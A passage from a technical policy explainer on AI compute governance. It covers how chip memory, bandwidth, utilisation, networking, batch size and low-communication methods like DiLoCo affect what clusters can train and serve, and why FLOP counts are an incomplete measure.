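| Time to multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices | 1.1 milliseconds | 7.4 milliseconds |
| Tokens per second from a 70 GB model, one user | 48 | 57 |

For large matrix multiplications, the H100 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20. To generate text for a single user, both chips have to read the model's 70 gigabytes once per token, which limits the H100 to 3,350 / 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second and the H20 to 4,000 / 70 ≈ 57. The H20's limit is about 19% higher.

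Serving one user at a time is wasteful, so companies use batching, which means generating tokens for many users together. The chip reads the parameters once and uses them for everybody, so a batch of 20 users involves about 20 operations per byte. If the parameters were all the chip had to read, the H20 would reach its arithmetic limit of about 2,100 tokens per second with 37 users. The H100 would overtake it at around 45 users and reach its own limit of about 14,000 tokens per second with 295.

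But each user also takes up memory. While generating, the chip keeps a cache of intermediate results for every token in the conversation so far, and it must reread that cache for each new token. Users share the parameters but not the caches. Suppose each conversation needs 1 gigabyte. With 70 gigabytes of parameters loaded, an H100 has room for 10 conversations and an H20 for 26. Each step on the H100 then reads 80 gigabytes and yields 10 tokens, which works out to about 420 tokens per second. Each step on the H20 reads 96 gigabytes and yields 26 tokens, or about 1,080 per second. The H20's lead has grown from 19% to a factor of 2.6, mostly because of its 16 additional gigabytes.

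The example favours the H20, because the model only just fits on one chip. A company could spread the model over several H100s, which would leave more space for caches on each, or shorten its numbers to 8 bits. With a smaller model or short conversations, batches could grow large enough for the H100's faster arithmetic to matter. The number of H20s that equal one H100 therefore depends on the model and how it is run, even though the two chips have the same manufacturer and basic design.

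### Utilisation in practice

The roofline is an upper limit, and real workloads fall short of it. The utilisation figures given earlier ranged from about 21% to 43%. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, reports more than 50% on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100.

Even in training, memory accounts for some of the lost utilisation. The large matrix multiplications perform many operations per byte of data moved, but the steps between them, such as rescaling the results, perform very few. Erben and colleagues describe congestion as data moves through memory, and add that some calculations must wait for others to finish. In a mixture-of-experts model, some experts also receive more tokens than others, so the chips with lighter loads sit idle. Chips also wait for data from one another over the network, and over a long run, crashes and restarts lower average utilisation.

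Developers sometimes do extra arithmetic to save memory. Training produces intermediate results that the backward pass needs later, and a developer short of memory can discard them and compute them again. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight. Most reports of utilisation count only the six, so a chip that performs these operations at 53% of its peak would have a reported utilisation of 40%. The Commission also lets developers leave this recomputation out of a model's total, so two developers who train the same model on chips with different amounts of memory should arrive at the same total.

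Utilisation also depends on which peak one divides by. DeepSeek reported that pretraining its V3 model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed. By the rule of thumb, this is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 340 trillion FLOP per second on each chip. That is 35% of the 16-bit peak but only 17% of the 8-bit peak, and DeepSeek did most of the multiplications in 8 bits. Shorter formats can therefore lower measured utilisation while speeding up training. In the earlier example, with 15% of the arithmetic in 16 bits, a run on a chip that is four times as fast in 4 bits as in 16 could never exceed 69% of the 4-bit peak, even if nothing else slowed it down.

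Low utilisation also leaves room to improve. An operator who raises it from 20% to 40% doubles the useful work from the same machines, but a record of their peak FLOP/s would not change.

### Separate chips for prompts and answers

An operator can raise inference output without faster chips by dividing the work between two groups of chips. Reading prompts depends on arithmetic and writing answers depends on memory, so one group reads the prompt and builds the cache, then sends the cache to the other group, which generates the answer. Engineers call this disaggregated inference.

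Suppose a company has one H100 and one H20 and runs the 70-gigabyte model, which has 35 billion parameters at two bytes each. Every request has a prompt of 4,000 tokens and an answer of 400. Reading the prompt takes 2 × 35 billion × 4,000 = 2.8 × 10^14 operations, which at peak speed takes the H100 0.28 seconds and the H20 1.89 seconds. At the batched speeds calculated above, about 420 tokens per second for the H100 and 1,080 for the H20, each answer uses 0.96 seconds of the H100's time or 0.37 seconds of the H20's.

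If each chip handles whole requests, the H100 completes about 0.81 per second and the H20 about 0.44, or 1.25 together. If the H100 only reads prompts and the H20 only writes answers, the H100 could handle 3.5 requests per second and the H20 2.7, so the pair completes 2.7. Output more than doubles with the same combined peak of 1,137 trillion FLOP/s. Real chips do not read prompts at peak speed, but output would still roughly double if both managed only half of it. The calculation ignores the time needed to send each cache from one chip to the other.

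Separating the phases can help even when the chips are identical, because long prompts no longer interrupt the answers that other users are waiting for, and the operator can choose the best batch size for each phase. Some manufacturers have also designed chips for one phase alone. In September 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a chip for reading long prompts, with cheaper and slower memory than its main AI chips. Groq, whose technology Nvidia has since licensed for $20 billion, instead made chips that hold the model in on-chip memory, which can move up to 150 terabytes per second, against about 8 for Nvidia's B200. Each Groq chip has only a few hundred megabytes of this memory, so a 70-gigabyte model needs more than a hundred chips.

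### What a FLOP count removes and what it hides

Most of these differences do not affect the total operation count of a finished training run. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours on H100s or 47 million on H20s. A developer using H20s needs far more chips or far more time, but a 16-bit multiplication gives practically the same result on either chip. Peak speed, bandwidth and utilisation affect how long the run takes and what it costs, but a model threshold depends on neither. Number format is the main difference between operations that the total does not show, and on present evidence it changes an operation's value much less than its cost.

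FLOP/s is an incomplete measure because it describes a chip's peak arithmetic speed, regardless of how the chip is used. Two chips with the same peak can differ several-fold in how much text they generate, and a chip with a lower peak can generate more than one with a higher peak. An H20 is equivalent to 0.15 H100s by arithmetic speed and 1.2 by memory bandwidth.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide system for pausing dangerous training runs. They accept that memory and the connections between chips affect what a system can do, but prefer FLOP and FLOP/s as the trigger. They would use the other measures only for secondary checks, because these are complex and vary too much. That choice is reasonable for a rule about training, where large matrix multiplications dominate. It would be a poor choice for a rule limiting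 how many copies of a model someone can run, since a buyer could choose chips with modest arithmetic speed and plenty of fast memory.

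## When two sets of chips are not equal: networks and cluster size

Frontier developers train a model on tens of thousands of chips at once. Two sets with the same number of identical chips have the same total FLOP/s, but what each set can train also depends on the links between its chips. If the links are slow enough, a run that should take a hundred days could take centuries.

### Why one model needs so many chips

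Memory sets a minimum number of chips for training a model. A common training recipe needs about 16 bytes for each parameter: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient (the correction computed at each step), and 12 for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages. A model with one trillion parameters therefore needs 16 terabytes, the combined memory of 200 H100s. Newer hardware has lowered the number of chips needed. NVIDIA lists 20.7 terabytes for its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 of its latest chips, so one rack could hold the whole model.

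Finishing training in a practical amount of time requires even more chips, by a wide margin. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, which for a dense model with one trillion parameters means 20 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 200 H100s would need about 47 years. Finishing in 100 days would take about 35,000 H100s.

### Four ways to divide the work

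At each training step, the model processes a batch of tokens, and the software uses the resulting gradients to update the parameters. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes four ways of dividing this work among chips.

| Method | What it splits | What the chips send | How often | Link it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch, among several copies of the model | Gradients for every parameter | Once per step | Data-centre network |
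| Pipeline parallelism | The model's layers, into consecutive stages | Each token's intermediate results | At each boundary between stages, forward and back | Data-centre network |
| Tensor parallelism | The individual matrices | Partial results of each multiplication | After every one or two multiplications | Links inside a server or rack |
| Expert parallelism | The experts of a mixture-of-experts model | Each token's intermediate results, to its experts and back | In every layer that has experts | Preferably links inside a rack |

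Pipeline parallelism works like an assembly line. If the whole batch moved through together, only one stage would be busy at a time, so developers cut the batch into smaller pieces and feed them in one after another. With p stages and m pieces, the chips are idle for this share of the time:

idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

With eight stages, the idle share falls from 88% with one piece to 18% with 32. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes a newer schedule that postpones part of the backward pass to fill the gaps. This schedule can eliminate the idle time but needs about twice as much memory.

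Tensor parallelism puts far more demand on the network, because no chip can begin the next multiplication until the group has combined its results from the last one. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, splitting a 100-layer model eight ways by tensor parallelism moves about 200 times as much data as splitting it eight ways by pipeline parallelism.

By the same formulas, expert parallelism moves about 12 times as much data as pipeline parallelism if each token goes to one expert per layer, and more if it goes to several, as in most recent models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports that the shift to mixture-of-experts models has reduced the arithmetic needed to build large models but greatly increased the bandwidth needed between chips.

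Developers combine these methods because the number of chips is the product of all the splits, while the amount of data moved depends on each split separately. Epoch AI gives the example of Falcon-180B, a 2023 model trained on 4,096 chips. Its developers split each matrix among 8 chips and the layers into 8 stages, so one copy of the model occupied 64 chips. They ran 64 copies in parallel.

### From the rack to the data-centre network

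Bandwidth falls sharply with each step away from the chip. The table gives speeds per chip for three generations of Nvidia hardware. The GB300 figures come from StorageReview's *NVIDIA launches Vera Rubin architecture at CES 2026*, and the Vera Rubin figures from Nvidia's current specifications. The table shows half the advertised speeds for NVLink and for Vera Rubin's network connection, because those count both directions. The advertised network speeds of the other two systems already count only one.

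| | H100 server | GB300 rack | Vera Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips joined by NVLink | 8 | 72 | 72 |
| Chip to its own memory | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Chip to chip over NVLink, each way | 0.45 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 1.5 TB/s |
| Chip to the data-centre network, each way | 0.05 TB/s | 0.1 TB/s | 0.225 TB/s |

In all three systems, a chip can exchange data with the other chips in its NVLink group seven to nine times as fast as with the rest of the data centre, so developers keep tensor parallelism inside the group. The larger groups in the newer racks let them spread each matrix, or a layer's experts, over up to 72 chips instead of 8 without using the slower network.

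Between racks, data passes through layers of switches, mostly over optical fibre. These parts can be harder to obtain than the chips. Jin (2026), in *В крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска*, names optical links and network equipment as the key constraint on expanding Colossus 2, the newer of xAI's two large sites in Memphis. (xAI is now part of SpaceX.)

### One exchange of gradients

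Suppose a developer trains the dense trillion-parameter model with data parallelism, running 32 copies on 1,024 H100s each. At two bytes per parameter, each copy's gradients take up 2 terabytes. After every step, the copies must add up their gradients so that they all make the same update.

In an efficient two-stage method, each copy first collects one portion of the gradients from all the others and adds it up, then sends the total back to them. With N copies, each copy sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradients, which is close to twice their size, or about 4 terabytes.

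If each of the 1,024 chips in a copy has its own 400 Gbit/s connection, the copy can send 51 terabytes per second, and the exchange takes about 0.08 seconds. If the copy has to send everything through one 100 Gbit/s link, the exchange takes 320 seconds. Through a 1 Gbit/s link, the speed of a good home internet connection, it takes nearly nine hours.

How much these times matter depends on how much computing the chips do between exchanges. With a batch of about 16.8 million tokens, each copy of the model processes about 524,000 tokens per step, which takes 7.7 seconds at 40% utilisation. Training on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 million steps.

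| Connection from each copy | Time per exchange | Share of time spent computing | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 links of 400 Gbit/s | 0.08 seconds | 99% | 107 days |
| One link of 100 Gbit/s | 320 seconds | 2.3% | 12 years |
| One link of 1 Gbit/s | 8.9 hours | 0.02% | 1,200 years |

The chips are the same in every row, with a combined peak of 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. A rule that added up their speeds would treat the three arrangements as equal.

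The calculation slightly overstates the delay for all three, because software can start sending the gradients for some layers while it is still computing others. That could eliminate most of the delay from a 0.08-second exchange, but at most a few seconds of the delay from a 320-second one. To train over slow links, a developer would have to exchange far less data or exchange it far less often, and methods for doing so exist.

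### Why a longer run cannot replace a larger cluster

A developer with few chips could try to compensate by running them for longer. 1,000 chips running for 29 days supply as many GPU-hours as 29,000 chips running for one day. But a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million GPU-hours on H100s, and 1,000 chips would need about eight years to supply them.

Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that training runs rarely last more than six months. In a longer run, the hardware and training methods could become obsolete before the model was finished. Extending the run of 10^26 FLOP from 100 days to six months reduces the number of H100s needed from about 29,000 to 16,000.

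A simple model shows why waiting can be better than starting early. Suppose a developer has a fixed release date and can choose when to begin. A later start leaves less time but gives access to a larger cluster. If the available computing speed grows exponentially, the developer completes the most operations with a run of this length:

best run length = 1 / ln(yearly growth factor)

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. At that rate, the best length for a training run is about ten months. A developer who started two years before the release date would complete fewer operations than one who waited fourteen months and used the newer cluster. Improvements in training methods shorten the best length further, because a long run commits the developer to older methods.

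This reasoning does not apply to a developer who cannot get more chips, for example because of export controls. They lose nothing by starting early and might accept a run of a year or more. With 10,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 290 days, which is slow but possible. A longer run can therefore make up for a cluster two or three times too small, but not for one thirty times too small.

### The critical batch size

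Adding chips also has diminishing returns, even with a fast network. In the example above, a developer could use a hundred times as many copies of the model and divide the same batch among them. Each copy would then compute for only 0.08 seconds per step, but exchanging gradients would still take 0.08 seconds. The run would finish about 50 times as fast, and half of each chip's time would be wasted.

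The usual remedy is a larger batch, which gives each copy more to do between exchanges and reduces the number of steps the run needs. This works up to a point, because the gradient from one batch is an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but once the direction of the update is clear, more precision helps little. The critical batch size is roughly the largest batch a developer can use without needing more tokens to reach the same loss.

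Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, quotes a standard formula for the trade-off, which dates from 2018:

(steps / minimum steps − 1) × (tokens / minimum tokens − 1) = 1

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. A batch ten times as large takes 1.1 times the minimum steps but 11 times the minimum tokens, which cuts the number of steps by 45% and multiplies the computing work by 5.5. Schaipp notes that the formula wrongly implies that the smallest possible batch always makes the best use of data. In practice, very small batches do worse with the usual training algorithm.

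In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly. They defined it as the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. Starting from partly trained versions of two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, they trained copies of each for another 2 billion tokens with different batch sizes. The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 texts of 4,096 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens. The pattern was similar for both models.

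They then trained the smaller model again, doubling the batch size twice during the run. This run took 43% fewer steps than the original and reached a slightly lower loss.

Other experiments suggest that the critical batch size depends mainly on the number of training tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula from earlier work, in which the critical batch size is about 22.9 × tokens^0.47. For 20 trillion training tokens, this gives about 41 million tokens.

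*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical batch size from the optimal one, which gives the best final model. Estimates of the optimal size vary even more. For training on 20 trillion tokens, the four formulas that Schaipp compares give batch sizes from about 16 million to 120 million tokens. All four extrapolate far beyond the experiments they are based on, so it is hard to predict how many chips a frontier run could use efficiently.

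### Epoch AI's estimate of the limits

In 2024 Erdil, then at Epoch AI, and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a training run could become before moving data took up too much of the time. Testing this directly would have needed millions of chips, so they built a simulator. It represents a language model as a stack of matrix multiplications and uses the published speeds of real chips and networks. For a run of a given size, it searches combinations of the four kinds of parallelism to find the smallest cluster that could finish in three months.

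They set the limit of efficient scaling where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. On H100s, dense models reached this limit at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP and mixture-of-experts models at about 7 × 10^28. The limit for dense models on the older A100 was slightly higher, at 3 × 10^28, because the H100 improved on the A100's arithmetic speed more than on its memory and network connections. A cluster of faster chips can thus reach its data-movement limit at a smaller training run.

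Past this limit, a developer can still train a larger model by accepting lower utilisation. A second limit, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall, is absolute. Latency is the delay that remains before a result is ready to use, however much bandwidth there is. It creates this limit because a model's layers have to run one after another, and so do the training steps.

For a model with 120 layers, Epoch AI counts two matrix multiplications per layer in each of the forward and backward passes, or 480 per step, each taking at least 9 microseconds. A step therefore takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so three months allows about 1.8 billion steps. With 4 million tokens in each batch and 20 training tokens per parameter, the largest possible model has just under 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, and adding more chips would not allow a larger run in the same time.

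Both limits are sensitive to batch size. In the latency calculation, a batch four times as large allows a model four times as large, trained on four times as many tokens, so the limit on compute is 16 times higher. When Epoch AI reran its full model with an earlier version of the rule that the critical batch size grows with tokens^0.47, utilisation began to fall at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28.

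The simulation is also optimistic in assuming that chips never fail and that every expert in a mixture-of-experts model receives the same number of tokens. The figure of 2 × 10^28 is best read as a rough estimate for the hardware and training methods of 2024.

### What has changed since 2024

Larger NVLink groups have eased one of the constraints. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated a hypothetical cluster in which NVLink joined every H100, and the largest training run that was efficient for dense models rose twenty-fold, to 4 × 10^29 FLOP. A rack of 72 chips provides only part of that gain, since a frontier run still needs hundreds of racks.

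Network speed has kept up with chip speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but not in 4-bit. In 16-bit, a Rubin chip is about 4 times as fast as an H100, and its connection to the data-centre network is 4.5 times as fast. But a developer training in 4-bit can use up to 35,000 trillion FLOP/s per Rubin chip, which is 18 times the H100's peak in 8-bit, the shortest format the H100 supports. Each chip finishes its arithmetic sooner in a shorter format, and then has to wait for data.

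NVIDIA projects that training a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters would take a quarter as many Rubin chips as GB200s. Rubin does 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic about 3.5 times as fast as the GB200, which accounts for most of that gain. Better memory and links presumably account for the rest.

Training runs have also grown. When Epoch AI published its analysis in 2024, the largest known run used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch expected developers to reach the estimated limit of 2 × 10^28 in around three years. The largest known run listed by *Power & grid demand*, a website that reproduces Epoch AI's data, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is ten times the 2024 record but one-fortieth of the limit. If the largest run kept growing 4.2-fold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would reach the limit in early 2028. Developers now disclose little about their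 training runs, so larger ones may already have taken place.

### The largest clusters in late 2026

Three American sites top Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which estimates the electrical power available to computing hardware. In November 2026, the Amazon site in New Carlisle that Anthropic uses had about 1,037 megawatts, Colossus 2 had about 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had about 824.

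Epoch AI also expresses capacity in H100-equivalents, based on peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The record capacity was about 100,000 in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. For the second half of 2026, Epoch projects 1.1 million for Colossus 2 and about 1 million each for Abilene and Meta's Prometheus site.

SpaceX's own figures are higher. According to 驱动之家's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026), Elon Musk said in September that Colossus 2 was running 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips, with another 660,000 to follow by the end of the year. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, puts the planned total at 1.44 million, including the chips in the older Colossus 1.

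The first 220,000 of the new chips were due within days, but Epoch AI's November estimate of 946 megawatts leaves little power for them. Spread over 770,000 chips, that is only 1.2 kilowatts each, less than a GB300 uses at full power. Either the expansion was running late or the estimate is too low. Epoch AI says about a fifth of its power estimates may be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

A site with a million H100-equivalents, running 16-bit training at 40% utilisation for 100 days, could perform about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP. This is about a sixth of Epoch AI's limit for efficient scaling and 35 times the 10^26 FLOP that American policy has used as a threshold. A 10^26 FLOP run would need about 3% of the site's chips over the same period, and many smaller data centres now have that many.

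But the capacity of a data centre is an upper limit on the size of the largest cluster inside it. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings with a shared owner or operator, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, which "may or may not be networked together". One site can also serve several customers. Epoch AI lists SpaceX, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2.

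Operators can build clusters larger than a single site can hold by linking several sites. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that clusters of more than 100,000 chips are outgrowing single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to connect sites in different regions.

Rents may already reflect the difference between a large cluster and the same number of chips spread across small ones. According to IT之家's *马斯克在线急租现成的英伟达GB300算力，专供Grok推理* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in December that contract prices for B300 and GB300 chips had fallen by 10% in November. Musk replied that this average combined markedly rising rents for large clusters with high-quality networks and falling rents for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips with slower networks.

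Musk gave no figures, and SpaceX has an interest in the claim because it rents out part of Colossus 2. But the company's plans are consistent with it. In the same exchange, Musk asked other companies for GB300s to run Grok for users, so that SpaceX could use all of Colossus 2's unrented capacity for training.

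## Whether the chips must be in one place

In the trillion-parameter example, training over 100 Gbit/s links took 12 years instead of 107 days, because the 32 copies of the model exchanged gradients after each of 1.2 million steps. Low-communication training avoids most of this delay by having groups of chips train separately for many steps between exchanges. If the finished model is about as good as one trained with exchanges after every step, a developer can spread tens of thousands of chips across different cities instead of putting them all at one site.

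### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the method on which most later work builds. The name is short for Distributed Low-Communication, and the researchers work at Google DeepMind. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every group of chips starts with an identical copy of the shared model.
2. Each group trains its copy on its own part of the data for H steps, without contacting the others. Experiments have mostly used values of H between 24 and 500.
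3. Each group calculates how far its parameters have moved since the round began, and the groups average these changes.
4. A second algorithm, called the outer optimiser, uses the average change to update the shared model, and the next round begins.

Suppose one parameter starts a round at 1.00, and four groups move it to 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96. The average change is −0.07, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.93. The outer optimiser also keeps a running record of earlier changes. If recent rounds lowered the parameter too, the optimiser sets it below 0.93. Douillard, Feng and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly by comparison.

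Each exchange covers every parameter, so it is as large as in ordinary training, but it happens only once every H steps. In the trillion-parameter example, a group computes for 7.7 seconds per step. With H = 500, it works alone for 64 minutes and then spends 320 seconds on the exchange, or 0.64 seconds per step. The chips compute 92% of the time, and the run takes 115 days instead of 12 years. Over a 1 Gbit/s link, each exchange takes nearly nine hours, so the run would still last 2.7 years.

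These figures assume that the model needs the same number of steps as before, which may not be true. The groups drift apart during a round, and the average of several separately trained models is not the model that one large cluster would have produced. Only experiments can show how much this matters.

### The first experiments

Douillard, Feng and colleagues tested DiLoCo mainly on a model with 150 million parameters, using eight groups of chips that exchanged updates every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of data and computing. The groups started from a model already trained normally for 24,000 steps, but starting from scratch made little difference.

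Increasing the number of groups from eight to 64 took eight times as much data and computing but barely improved perplexity, to 14.96.

Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024), in *OpenDiLoCo*, tried the method over real long-distance connections. They work at Prime Intellect, a startup that trains models over the internet. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on four servers in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware, each with eight H100s. The connections between the servers ran at 127 to 935 Mbit/s. The servers trained separately for about 67 minutes at a time and then took five minutes to exchange updates, so communication used 6.9% of the time.

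The quality was lower than with ordinary training. In a test with the same model and number of groups, perplexity was 11.14 with an exchange every 500 steps and 10.76 with one every 125, against 10.52 for ordinary training. In loss, which most of the later papers use, the gaps are about 2.4% and 1%.

### Sending less and waiting less

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to DiLoCo. The groups of chips exchange the model a few layers at a time instead of all at once, which reduces the peak load on the network. They continue training while the data travels, and they use only 4 bits for each number they send.

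The team trained a model with one billion parameters on 250 billion tokens, using two groups of chips. The loss was 2.45, the same as with ordinary training, while the data exchanged fell from 4,418 terabytes to 11. They estimate that the run would take 8.75 hours over a 1 Gbit/s connection, compared with 1,097 hours for ordinary training. In the trillion-parameter example, sending 4-bit numbers would shorten the run over a 1 Gbit/s link from 2.7 years to about 11 months.

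Training with only two groups is a mild test. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) varied the number of groups and the size of the model, with an exchange every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than with ordinary training.

| Parameters | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
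| 90 million | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

Results get worse with more groups and better with larger models. With two groups, the larger models did slightly better than with ordinary training. The outer optimiser seems to be the reason, because even a single group that used one, with no other group to exchange updates with, beat ordinary training at every model size. DiLoCo also worked well with larger batches, so a developer could use more chips at once.

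Charles and colleagues also simulated the bandwidth needed to train larger models. Keeping chips computing 95% of the time while training Llama 3.1 405B would require about 324 Gbit/s between sites with ordinary training, 34 Gbit/s if the sites exchanged updates every 100 steps, and 13 Gbit/s if they did so every 300 steps.

### Failures and mixed chips

In these versions of DiLoCo, the groups still moved from round to round together, so a broken or slow group could hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. While each group keeps training, a central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, waits briefly for others, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data.

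They tested the method on dense models with up to 9 billion parameters, using eight groups. The 9-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks and 55.3 on image benchmarks, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 with ordinary training. With 16 groups, a smaller model did slightly worse overall. They also cite a study by Acker and colleagues (2025) in which a variant of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training, so good results may depend on careful tuning.

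The main benefit was coping with chip failures. The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed about every 26 seconds. Ordinary training spent 58% of its chip time on useful work, even with software that could drop failed chips and continue. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups spent 88%. A model with 5 billion parameters trained under these conditions scored about the same on text with either method.

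In another experiment, which bears on whether chips are interchangeable, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of Google's TPU at once, with four groups on each. The slowest groups ran 18% behind the fastest, and the team added another 10% of random variation. When every group had to wait for the slowest, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. With Decoupled DiLoCo the chips never waited, and the model scored 55.3 on text, against 54.4 with waiting. Without the grace period, however, the text score fell to 51.4 and the image score fell from 37.0 to 25.7.

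Chips that could not easily share a job inside one cluster can therefore share one as separate groups. But the test was small, and the two types of chip came from the same company and had similar speeds. It provides little evidence about combining H100s with H20s, whose training speeds differ almost sevenfold.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports training a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. The regions were connected at 2 to 5 Gbit/s, and training ran more than 20 times as fast as ordinary training did over the same connections. Douillard and colleagues call this comparison somewhat contrived, since a company planning a large run would buy more bandwidth.

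### One company with several sites

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that policy debates often confuse two situations. In what they call "distributed training", a single organisation coordinates chips at several distant sites. In "decentralised training", a community pools its chips without a central coordinator. Both can use DiLoCo, but they differ greatly in scale and in how easily a government could identify the participants.

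Large companies already train models across multiple sites. Kryś and colleagues list Google's Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as examples, although neither company has said how far apart the data centres were. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published in October 2025, reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across neighbouring buildings and that Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion parameters between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

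Companies spread training across sites mainly because few places can supply several gigawatts to one customer, while many power plants have a few hundred megawatts to spare. Epoch AI worked out what it would take to run 10 gigawatts of chips as one cluster. Its plan has 23 sites near gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States, joined in a ring by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. In about 100 days, the sites could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's.

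In this plan, the sites exchange gradients after every step, as in ordinary training, instead of using DiLoCo, so the exchanges must be fast. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and trains on batches of 1.1 billion tokens. Each batch takes about five seconds to process. To lengthen the run by no more than 5%, each exchange must take less than a quarter of a second.

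Distance is a minor problem, because light travels through 4,800 kilometres of fibre in 24 milliseconds. The amount of data is a bigger one. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients total 1.15 million gigabits, and sending them in 0.19 seconds requires a connection of 6 million Gbit/s between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres.

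A mixture-of-experts model makes this harder than a dense one would. The sites have to exchange gradients for all 72 trillion parameters, but the amount of computing between exchanges depends on the 4 trillion active ones. With DiLoCo and an exchange every 100 steps, a connection of about 46,000 Gbit/s would be enough, which is less than a quarter of that transatlantic cable's capacity. A company that can afford the fibre may still prefer ordinary training because it doesn't put the model's quality at risk.

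The weakest part of the estimate is the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolates from much smaller experiments. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. If the largest useful batch were 110 million tokens instead of 1.1 billion, each step would take half a second, and the same exchange could make the run about 45% longer.

Although training across distant sites is feasible, Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to connect distant ones only when they run out of power. Long links add points of failure, and construction across several states requires many permits. A future training method might also need more communication than the links between sites could carry. In its work on the power demands of training, Epoch AI notes that companies still plan several sites of more than a gigawatt by 2030, even though Google DeepMind has already trained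 models across multiple campuses.

### Many contributors on the internet

Volunteers and small companies have far slower connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s. At that speed, exchanging updates after every step, as in ordinary training, would take about 5,000 years for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Exchanging updates every 500 steps would reduce this to roughly ten years, and also sending 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones would reduce it to a little over one year.

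Real projects have relied on better connections and smaller models. In 2024, Prime Intellect used 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. Each group of chips worked alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, then spent seven minutes exchanging 8-bit updates with the others. Kryś and colleagues observe that models trained this way have done worse than others of similar size. Epoch AI instead compares models by the amount of computing used to train them, and finds INTELLECT-1 about as capable as a smaller conventional model that used a similar amount.

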